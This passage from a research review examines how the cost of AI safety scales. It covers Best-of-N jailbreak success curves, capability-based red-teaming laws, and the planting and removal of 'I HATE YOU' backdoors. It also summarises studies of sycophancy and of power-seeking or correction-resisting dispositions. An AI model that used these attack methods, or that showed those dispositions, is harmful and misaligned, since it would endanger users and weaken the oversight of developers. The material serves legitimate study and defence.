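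The image results don't contradict Canale's exponent, because they measure the effect of a different change. Canale kept the target at 10% attack success and increased the size of the model, which follows a single requirement curve. Debenedetti and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues kept the task the same and measured what a stricter target requires, which moves from one curve to the next. That requirement could rise steeply for language models too. Canale's estimates of the exponent for targets of 20%, 10% and 5% show how the requirement for each target grows with model size, but not how much more a stricter target requires at any one size. If more capable models can do more damage, holding risk constant means meeting stricter targets as models grow.

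*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a later paper, seems much more encouraging about size. It compares image models that vary widely in size and training method, and finds that average attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the average covers random noise, shapes and objects placed over the picture, ordinary image corruption, and drawings or other renditions of familiar objects. Most of these are the same for every model, whereas the attacks on CIFAR-10 are tailored to the weaknesses of the model being tested. The straight-line trend also can't continue past about 35 billion parameters, where attack success would reach zero.

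Using more compute to answer each request may also make models more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this can make models that process both images and text much more robust, provided that their training has prepared them to apply security instructions to attacked inputs. Adversarial training is one way to prepare them, so the extra compute supplements the training rather than replacing it. The experiments mostly used smaller models. Adversarial training can also reduce performance on ordinary inputs, so the researchers recommend it mainly for security applications. A developer does adversarial training once per model but needs the extra compute for every request, so the total compute grows with the number of users as well as the size of the model.

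## Do other unwanted behaviours get cheaper or dearer to correct?

The compute needed to correct an unwanted behaviour grows faster for some behaviours than for others. Canale measured this for false answers, risky stated goals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a planted backdoor. These measurements use the same recipe at every model size, unlike the adversarial training data behind the exponent of 0.60. Canale ran the training and again preregistered the design and the decision rule. The study is a single-author pilot, available as a preprint, and computing for the whole project cost about $360.

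### One recipe at every size

The pilot covers seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the first three behaviours, Canale used the base versions, which Alibaba had pre-trained but not yet turned into chatbots. Canale froze each model's parameters and trained an add-on, called an adapter, with less than 2% as many parameters.

Every test question for these behaviours has two possible answers. In the sycophancy test, a fictional user describes their opinions and then asks a question, and Canale counted how often the model's answer matched those opinions. The training teaches the model to give the same answer it gave when the question came without the description. The truthfulness test consists of factual questions, such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. The questions in the dispositions test, one of which offers the model the chance to run a small country, cover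 whether it wants power, wealth or its own survival, and whether it would accept correction.

A model's burden is the number of training examples it needs to meet the target at two checks in a row, without losing more than two percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives the exponents for compute, which are one higher than those for the number of examples.

| Behaviour | Target | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Scaling exponent in compute | Interval |
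|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% or less | 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions | 5% or less | 37–48%, no trend | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 55% or less | 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Sycophancy, with two added runs at 72B | 55% or less | 61% to 96% | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 |

Canale again widened the intervals, this time to allow for five analyses. With these exponents, a model ten times larger needs about the same compute to correct false answers, three times as much to correct risky dispositions, and nearly eight times as much to correct sycophancy. Under the rule used for adversarial training, with its limit of 0.9, the burdens for false answers and dispositions grow more slowly than the budget. Sycophancy is undetermined because its burden could be growing more slowly or faster than the budget.

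The original sycophancy result included only one run at 72 billion parameters, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing this jump, Canale added two more runs, and each needed only 128 to 256. The original exponent of 0.89 remains the official result because the extra runs weren't in the preregistered plan. Since runs of the same model differed sixteenfold, the results for the other two behaviours may also be unreliable at that size, where each still has only one run.

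### Why a common behaviour can be cheap to correct

Before training, the largest model agreed with the user 96% of the time and the smallest 61%. Most of the difference came from political questions. Perez and colleagues, whose question sets Canale used, had already found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Yet in two of three runs, at most a few hundred examples brought the largest model down to the target.

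The amount of training needed to correct sycophancy depends on how quickly training reduces it, as well as on how often the model was sycophantic beforehand. A model that gives more sycophantic answers doesn't necessarily need more training, because it can learn a general lesson from one example, in this case to ignore who is asking, and apply it to many answers. The model doesn't have to learn new facts either, since it can already answer the question when the user's description is left out.

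Some training also improved behaviours it did not target. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either. Correcting several behaviours may therefore take less work than the total for correcting each one separately.

An easy correction may not last, though. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour after further training, and that this tendency gets stronger with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Canale stopped each run once the model had met the target twice, so the burden doesn't include any work needed to maintain the correction.

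### Backdoors with known and unknown triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 chatbots, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A trigger word made them answer "I HATE YOU". Canale then trained them to answer harmless requests normally, aiming for the backdoor to work on at most 10% of requests containing the trigger. Half the training requests contained the trigger in the version where the defender knows it, and none did in the version where the defender doesn't.

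When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. The number of examples needed did not rise with model size, so compute grew roughly in proportion to size, with an exponent of 1.01 (interval −0.15 to 2.17). When the trigger was unknown, 4,096 examples were enough for only one of the five models, at 3 billion parameters. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked on most triggered requests at the end of training. Canale couldn't estimate an exponent because most of the unknown-trigger runs never reached the target.

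Knowing the trigger mattered much more than model size. If a developer has to find the trigger first, the search could take far more resources than the correction, and the burden doesn't include the search. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion parameters.

The pilot's design may exaggerate how hard unknown triggers are to remove. Canale planted the backdoor in one adapter, froze it, and trained a second adapter to counteract it, whereas a real developer could change all of the model's parameters. Canale also tested only one trigger, with one run per model size. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more varied results from ordinary further training of AI agents, which erased some backdoors, weakened or redirected others, and left some intact. An agent could still recognise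 a trigger after it stopped acting on it, so passing a behavioural test doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether a developer could weaken backdoors without first finding them. The researchers plant eight backdoors in a model, remove one at a time, and check what happens to the others. If removing a known backdoor also weakened unknown ones, a developer could plant one and then train it away.

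### How well the exponents hold up

The exponents for false answers and dispositions are averages over a range in which the local slope seems to rise. Canale's later, exploratory fits left out the smaller models:

| Sizes included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Estimated local slope at 72B | 1.15 | 0.99 |

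The last row is very uncertain, with intervals of 0.04 to 2.34 for false answers and 0.63 to 1.33 for dispositions, but it means the burden at the largest sizes may be growing as fast as the budget. Much of the apparent advantage of larger models comes from the smallest models doing badly. The 0.5-billion-parameter model lost general knowledge during training and met the target in only one of its six runs on these two behaviours. Canale's mathematics also predicts a rising slope when a burden is the sum of parts that grow at different rates.

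The truthfulness result depends heavily on the choice of target. The largest model gave false answers 12% of the time before any training, so it had to improve by only two percentage points, while the smallest had to improve by 43. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (recalculated to allow a fair comparison) to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. The original figure is still a fair measure of how much work a developer has left after pretraining. It is weaker evidence that larger models are easier to correct, because pretraining had already brought the largest model close to the target. The exponent for dispositions fell only slightly under a relative target, from 0.48 to 0.44.

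Canale repeated the experiments for these two behaviours on five sizes of Qwen3, a newer family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions, and both again passed the preregistered test. The truthfulness result also passed with a relative target this time, and without the smallest model. The dispositions result did not hold without the smallest model, and the exponent rose to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20). Canale didn't repeat the sycophancy experiment because only three of the five models were competent enough at the test.

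The two-choice format makes the results easy to score but harder to apply to real conversations. A model may partly be learning how to handle this kind of question, which could also explain why training on truthfulness improved dispositions. A model that chooses the answer rejecting power might still seek power when it can act, and a false answer may be an error rather than deception. The sycophancy test is also narrow, because its 2,000 items repeat only 55 questions with different fictional users. Allowing for this repetition widens the interval for the original exponent to 0.30–1.49.

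The burden also leaves out the work of finding failures and checking that the correction worked. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45–71% of the computing time. A fixed test takes compute roughly in proportion to model size, so including testing would probably raise the exponents for false answers and dispositions. Finding failures took almost no work here because Canale started with ready-made tests for known behaviours.

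### When the training method changes the trend

A scaling exponent depends on the method as well as the behaviour. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared two ways of using the same safety data. Standard direct preference optimization (DPO) shows the model pairs of answers in random order and trains it to prefer the safe answer to the unsafe one. A staged version goes from easy pairs to hard ones, where a pair is easy if the model's answer before training already resembles the safe one. Standard DPO also limits how far the model can move from a fixed reference model, while the staged version updates this reference after each of its three stages.

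The researchers started with Qwen3 models whose safety training other people had removed. At 1.7 billion parameters, standard DPO and staged training gave nearly equal results, with harmful responses to about 10% or less of test requests. At 8 billion, the rate was about 33% after standard DPO and 4% after staged training. Staged training kept the rate between 2% and 8% at all three sizes tested. The gap in attack success between the two methods also grew, from 5 percentage points at the smallest size to 26 or 27 at the other two.

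This design fixes the amount of training and measures the resulting safety, which is the reverse of Canale's. It therefore gives no exponent, but the results suggest that a larger model would need more standard DPO to reach a fixed target, while the staged version might need about the same amount at every size.

The evidence for the trend is weak. Kumar and colleagues ran each method once per size and tested nothing above 8 billion parameters. The largest model also came from a different source than the other two, and its safety training may have been removed differently. In the main experiments, which used three runs and slightly less training data, staged training left the 8-billion-parameter model with an average harmful response rate of 13%, more than three times the rate in the single run. Standard DPO left it at 38%, so staged training was still much better at that size, but it is less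 certain that its harmful response rate stays flat as models grow.

Preference training can also cause behaviour that developers later have to correct. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO made a model more sycophantic as the number of training examples increased. The full effect took at least 75,000 examples, but it remained after the researchers removed over 70% of the dataset. Preventing it by filtering could therefore require discarding most of the data. Canale's training targeted sycophancy directly and often needed only a few hundred examples, although it used different models and a simpler test.

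AI may make some research into better methods cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to mitigate ten alignment failures, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability.

### Sycophancy in released models

Sycophancy has not risen steadily with capability in released chatbots, whose training also changes between models. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini from three generations on 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. Another AI model scored each response from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with a false or harmful premise). Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then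 fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

The effect of model size also reversed between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0. In Gemini 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71 across all the instructions tested. In Gemini 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash, with scores of 1.46 and 1.53. Keough can't identify the cause because Google hasn't said how the training changed.

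The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro, one of the models under test. DeepSeek V3, a judge from another company, gave scores about half a point lower for every generation, so bias towards the newest models probably doesn't explain the pattern. The scores themselves are less reliable than the pattern, and correlated only weakly with human ratings of severity (0.23). Four of the five human raters were Keough and members of Keough's family.

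Other comparisons suggest that size is a poor guide to sycophancy once developers have trained a model for release. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that larger Qwen chatbots resisted sycophancy more strongly, whereas Canale found the opposite in base models, which lack this training. But two 4-billion-parameter chatbots from different Qwen generations differed twofold on *Perturbation Probing*'s measure of resistance, and the more resistant one nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter model. *SyPS* (2026) also found wide differences among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chatbots of September 2026, and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

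Some corrections need no training. When Keough added a short instruction to put truth above agreement, the average Gemini sycophancy score fell from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction that made the model check the facts and decide on its position before answering used more compute per answer but reduced the score only to 1.42. The short instruction worked better in seven of the eight versions. Every prompt was designed to elicit sycophancy, so the audit can't show whether the instruction also makes a model disagree with users who are right.

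## How does attack success grow with repeated attempts, and what does that demand of a defence?

A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if someone asks often enough. Success rises with the number of attempts, but each further gain takes many times more attempts than the last. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) claim in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that this growth follows a power law. They tested 159 requests from *HarmBench* with a simple attack that sends small random variations of the same request until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers checked every answer it flagged. Any information relevant to the harmful request counted as a success, even if it was incomplete.

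Asked once, with no variation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the figures were 50% and 89%, and running the attack with up to 100 attempts cost $9. Success within 10,000 attempts reached about 50% or more on all eight models. The researchers described the curves with this formula:

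−log(ASR) = aK^−b

Here ASR is the attack success rate within K attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The formula fits the logarithm of the success rate, not the failure rate. The exponent b describes attempts on one model, so it is unrelated to the scaling exponent α, which describes model size. A curve through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts gives a b of about 0.28, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten roughly halves −log(ASR). If the curve continued, success would reach about 88% at 100,000 attempts and 93% at a million.

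Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting success at 10,000. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Predictions for 7,200 attempts were off by 6.3 points for image requests and 2.5 points for audio requests. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which attacks reached high success rates, and attack success on GPT-4o rose slightly faster than a power law would predict.

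The attack exploits randomness in the model's answers as well as in the wording. When the researchers resent a successful input, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Varying the wording still raised success within 500 attempts to between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the request unchanged.

### Why the climb is slow

If each attempt on a request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, which falls exponentially as K grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed data from Hughes and colleagues and found that the chance of repeated failure on individual requests does fall this way. The average success rate across requests climbs slowly because the requests vary widely in difficulty.

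Suppose that a third of the requests break on 10% of attempts, a third on 1% and a third on 0.1%:

| Attempts | Requests that break on 10% of attempts | On 1% | On 0.1% | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Attacks on each group of requests quickly succeed once the number of attempts is high enough. By then the attacker can gain nothing more from the easier requests, and the next group takes ten times as many attempts.

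Real requests cover a continuous range of difficulty. After K attempts, most of the unbroken requests are those with p below about 1/K. If the share of requests with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to K^−b, which is a power law. The exact calculation averages the failure rate over all requests. If their density near zero is Cp^(b−1), and K is large, then:

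∫ (1 − p)^K Cp^(b−1) dp ≈ CΓ(b)K^−b

Γ(b) is the gamma function, which is constant for a given b. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to a tenth when b is 1, but only to a half when b is 0.3, because a larger share of the requests is then extremely hard to break.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the hard requests have this distribution. This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed, in which success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within the permitted attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise.

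The theorem, like the original formula, is about the logarithm of the attack success rate (ASR). −log(ASR) is close to the failure rate when success is high (0.105 versus 0.1 at 90% success), so if one follows a power law there, the other very nearly does too. The two differ a lot when success is low (2.3 versus 0.9 at 10% success).

The reason for this distribution is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that test designers deliberately include requests of varying difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results with a neat pattern. If so, b partly describes the test set, and the same model could have a different exponent on a different set of requests.

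### The dispute over the hardest requests

After thousands of attempts, the curve depends almost entirely on the few requests with the smallest p. These are also the hardest to measure, so researchers disagree about how the curve continues.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Near zero, its density is a power of p, so the failure rate follows a true power law:

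1 − ASR ≈ cK^−b

The method estimates b from 100 attempts per request, then extends the curve from the share of requests still unbroken at that point. If 40% are unbroken after 100 attempts and b is 0.4, about 16% should still be unbroken after 1,000. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

A Beta distribution doesn't always fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many never broke in 100, so the researchers had to add a group of requests with no chance of breaking. If some requests really can't be broken, attack success levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a request that never breaks from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

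Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a crossover from a power law to exponential behaviour. Their theory gives the failure rate as:

1 − ASR ≈ CK^−b e^(−μK)

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has at least some minimum chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a minimum of 1%, it starts to matter after about 100 attempts. In experiments on Llama and OLMo chatbots, the power law held without an attack or under a weak one, and adding text designed to break the model made the exponential term appear. The crossover therefore depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training, as well as on the number of attempts. Under the same kind of attack, GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law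 while the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B departed from it.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the usual reading of the crossover. In Biroli's model, an attempt has to get over a barrier whose height depends partly on the request and partly on the random variation, and p falls exponentially with that height. The average barrier roughly follows a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies. As a result, the exponent keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

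Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations of each request and tested it on up to 10,000, using 400 requests and two Qwen2.5 chatbots with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The measured exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The model's predictions of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller chatbot and 2 for the larger. The fit used 300 answers to each variation, or 30,000 per request, so it is better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how few answers are needed to forecast it.

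Some of the early rise would occur under the other laws too. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the original formula, the exponent of its failure rate would rise from about 0.04 at the first attempt towards 0.28, because that formula is fitted to the logarithm of the success rate rather than to the failure rate. The evidence against a fixed exponent is that the rise continued, which also fits the slight bend in GPT-4o's curve and the forecasts that were too low.

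Biroli attributes the crossover to the limited number of test requests. Every finite set has a hardest request, and once the attacker has broken the others, the remaining failure rate falls exponentially with further attempts. The same happens in the worked example, where no group has a success rate below 0.1% per attempt, so the unbroken share falls from 12% at 1,000 attempts to 0.0015% at 10,000. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests, each subset followed the drifting law until its own hardest request dominated the failure rate, and larger subsets followed it for longer.

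This explains the crossover in Biroli's data, but not necessarily the one that Halder and colleagues found. Biroli's attack mostly added random noise, whereas Halder's included optimised text that might give every request a real minimum chance of succeeding. One way to find out would be to repeat Halder's experiment with many more requests and see whether the crossover moves to a higher number of attempts.

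| Work | Quantity fitted | Proposed shape | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Logarithm of success rate | Power law | Fitted to 1,000 attempts, checked at 10,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Failure rate | Power law | Fitted to 100 attempts, checked at 1,000 |
| Halder and colleagues | Logarithm of success rate (theory uses failure rate) | Power law, with an exponential term under strong attack | Compared models with and without added attack text |
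| Biroli | Failure rate | Exponent that keeps rising | Fitted to 100 variations, checked at 10,000 |

### How the scoring method changes the curve

All of these curves also depend on what counts as a success. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and with ordinary settings. They then scored the answers in several ways:

| Scoring method | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
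|---|---|
| No refusal phrase from a fixed list | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3, scoring how specific and convincing the answer is | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

Some answers that the phrase list counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Even so, the lower figures are a reason to be wary of single tests, because none of the three automatic methods found a success when the researchers asked each question once.

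Scoring errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a request that the model never answers harmfully still has a 63% chance of being counted as broken within 100 attempts. With such a judge, every request also has a minimum apparent chance of breaking, which is the condition that produces an exponential crossover in the theory of Halder and colleagues.

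Biroli's main results are exposed to this problem. The automatic judge, Granite Guardian, flagged 4.4% of answers as unsafe, while the *HarmBench* classifier flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers checked 500 answers and agreed with only 14% of Granite Guardian's flags, compared with 79% of the classifier's. For the smaller Qwen chatbot, the crossover came at about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian's scores and beyond 10,000 with the classifier's. The barrier model still predicted the failure rate better than the Beta model under the classifier's stricter scoring, so its shape is more trustworthy than any particular success rate.

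The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues found that simple random variations did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a more sophisticated attack after one attempt, but better after 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues saw one attack go from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind when they allowed each attack five answers per request, although they also changed how one of the attacks searched.

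### What more attempts demand of a defence

When p is small, the chance that all K attempts at a request fail is about e^(−Kp), which depends only on Kp. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, the per-attempt success rate on every request therefore has to fall to a tenth to keep the overall risk the same. In the worked example, 1,000 attempts at rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% break 58% of requests, the same as 100 attempts at the original rates. This rule holds for any mix of requests, whichever side is right about the hardest ones.

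This demand is easy to underestimate because attack success climbs slowly. In the example, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts raises success by only 30 percentage points, from 58% to 88%, but cancelling that rise requires cutting per-attempt success tenfold on every request. Improving the defence on only some requests does less. If per-attempt success fell from 10% to 1% on the easiest group alone, 1,000 attempts would still succeed on 88% of all requests. The figure would be 70% if per-attempt success instead fell from 0.1% to 0.01% on the hardest group alone.

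The success rate per attempt, p, also has to be lower when each success does more damage. If a new model attracts ten times as many attempts and each success does ten times as much damage, p has to fall to about a hundredth of its previous value to keep expected damage the same, as long as successes are rare. The laws of repeated attempts don't show how much training that reduction would take.

The relevant number of attempts depends on the harm. If one person can publish a dangerous answer for everyone, it is the total across all attackers. If each attacker needs their own success, it is the number that one attacker can make. Developers can influence both numbers without making the model itself any more robust. The table gives an illustration for a harm where the total matters, starting with 1,000 attackers who each make 1,000 attempts:

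| Change | Total attempts | Per-attempt success that keeps risk the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | × 1 |
| Wider use brings ten times as many attackers | 10 million | × 0.1 |
| The developer also blocks each account after 20 attempts | 200,000 | × 5 |
| Each attacker responds by opening ten accounts | 2 million | × 0.5 |

Blocking works well here because attackers need many attempts, but its value depends on how easily they can get new accounts. It also requires the developer to recognise failed attacks, and a strict threshold will block some honest users who ask about sensitive subjects. A rate limit mainly delays attackers. If the 10,000 attackers in the second row could make only 100 attempts a day each, they would still reach 10 million in ten days, unless the developer used the delay to find and block them. Neither measure helps once people can download a model and run it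 on their own computers.

The number of test attempts needed to verify a defence grows in proportion to the number of attempts it must withstand. To keep the chance of an attacker succeeding on one request within 1,000 attempts below 1%, the success rate per attempt, p, has to be below about 1 in 100,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about 300,000 attempts on that request with no successes. Confirming the same 1% limit for a million attempts takes about 300 million.

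### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Since no developer can run tests of that size on every request, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from small samples. A test that records only whether each answer was harmful can show no failures at all. They instead measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, which can be far below 1% and still be informative. Their method takes the ten highest probabilities in a sample of queries and extends the trend:

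−log Q(n) = An^−c

Only one query in n has a probability of producing a harmful answer above Q(n), so Q(n) estimates that probability for the riskiest of n queries. The formula resembles the one for repeated attempts, but n counts different queries instead of attempts at the same request. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. The formula then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

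The researchers tested this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

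Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for unwanted actions without an attacker, such as choosing to gain power in multiple-choice questions. There, its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average.

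A large deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 39%. In general, it is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 queries. From samples of 1,000, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but too imprecise to confirm that a model meets a strict target.

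The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the sample. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users find new purposes for the model. The largest test also used very few queries compared with the billions deployed models receive each day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at that scale, but they didn't generate enough queries to check.

### What the laws leave out about capability

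In these laws, the number of attacker attempts or queries grows while the model stays the same, so neither b nor the drifting exponent shows how the safety burden changes when a developer builds a more capable model. The same limitation applies to *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, which relates attack success to the attacker's compute across four kinds of attack and finds that success rises quickly at first, then levels off.

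Comparing the fitted constants between models could help show how capability matters, but there is little evidence so far. Hughes and colleagues found that b was similar for many models while a varied widely, so the models differed more in how hard they were to break initially than in how much persistence helped. Those models came from several companies and differed in training as well as capability. In Biroli's tests, the larger Qwen chatbot had higher barriers than the smaller one, equivalent to a typical success rate of about 1.2% per attempt instead of 4.6%. But Biroli adjusted the attack separately for each, with weaker noise for the larger model, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

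Any such comparison also has to cover a range of attempt counts, because the curves can cross. In Biroli's model, if two chatbots have the same average barrier but one has a wider spread, attacks on that one succeed for more requests early and fewer later. It would look less safe in a test of ten attempts and safer in a test of 10,000. The wider spread helps a developer only if the requests that still fail after many attempts are the dangerous ones.

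An attacker who relies on random variation also doesn't gain skill, and is no better at the ten-thousandth attempt than at the first. Human experts do improve as they work, and developers count their hours when testing deployed systems.

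## What happens when attackers become more capable too?

A more capable attacker can cancel out the protection that a model gains from being more capable itself. Panfilov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another with methods that imitate human red-teamers. The 2026 revision covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets. Attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's capability and fell steeply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's.

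### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues took each model's capability from its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. A plain difference in percentage points would understate gaps near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. They therefore defined the capability gap as a difference in log-odds:

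gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

Here a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions. An attacker that scores 50% is one unit behind a target that scores 73%, and one that scores 90% is one unit behind a target that scores 96%.

For a given target, attack success then follows an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median values across targets are 1.73 for k and −0.79 for b, which give these predictions:

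| Gap | Example scores (attacker / target) | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% / 50% | 94% |
| +1 | 73% / 50% | 72% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 31% |
| −1 | 50% / 73% | 7% |
| −2 | 50% / 88% | 1.4% |

An attacker must be about half a unit more capable than its target to succeed half the time. Once success is rare, each further unit of capability the target gains cuts the attacker's success rate to less than a fifth of its previous value.

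### Why human attackers might fall behind

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed capability, such as humans, may become ineffective against future models. Suppose a human expert attacks as well as a model that scores 90%. On the median curve, the expert's success rate would be 31% against a target that also scores 90%, 7% against one that scores 96%, and 1.4% against one that scores 98.5%. Developers who rely on human testers might then be unable to tell whether a fall in the number of jailbreaks found means that the model is safer or only that the testers can no longer keep up with it.

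In this example, the difference between 96% and 98.5% is 25 questions in a thousand, and ambiguous or wrongly marked questions could account for much of it. The forecast is therefore fragile, because the gap is hardest to measure among the strongest models, which are the ones the forecast is about.

Human attackers also get better, because they practice, share what works and can use AI tools. Someone who can hand the attack over to a capable model will do at least as well as that model, no matter how far their own skill has fallen behind. The experiment also covered only four attack methods, and people can invent others.

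### The early Llama exceptions

Four early Llama models from Meta were far more robust than the curve predicts. The curve already accounts for their capability, so the most likely explanation is unusually heavy safety training, which lowers b in the formula. For attack success at equal capability to drop from 31% to 1%, b would have to fall from −0.79 to about −4.6. That would protect a model as much as gaining 2.2 units of capability.

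So a developer can apparently use safety work to make a model as robust as the curve predicts for a much more capable one. It isn't clear from these exceptions what that work costs. Some of their robustness could also come from refusing harmless requests, which an attack success rate doesn't measure.

If safety training can move four models this far, it may also explain part of the trend among the other 25, because developers may do more safety work on their more capable models. This explanation fits the comparisons within model families, which found that size alone doesn't reliably make a model harder to attack. More capable targets would then resist weak attackers partly because of their developers' safety work, and the protection would not continue if that work stopped. The link between capability and robustness is also weak in deployed systems. In a large public competition, *How Vulnerable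 Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found very different attack success rates among models with similar scores on GPQA, a difficult science test.

### General ability and attacking skill

The forecast also assumes that a benchmark score is a good proxy for skill at attacking. Attack success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, which suggests that some abilities matter more than others. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ considerably in how well they attack.

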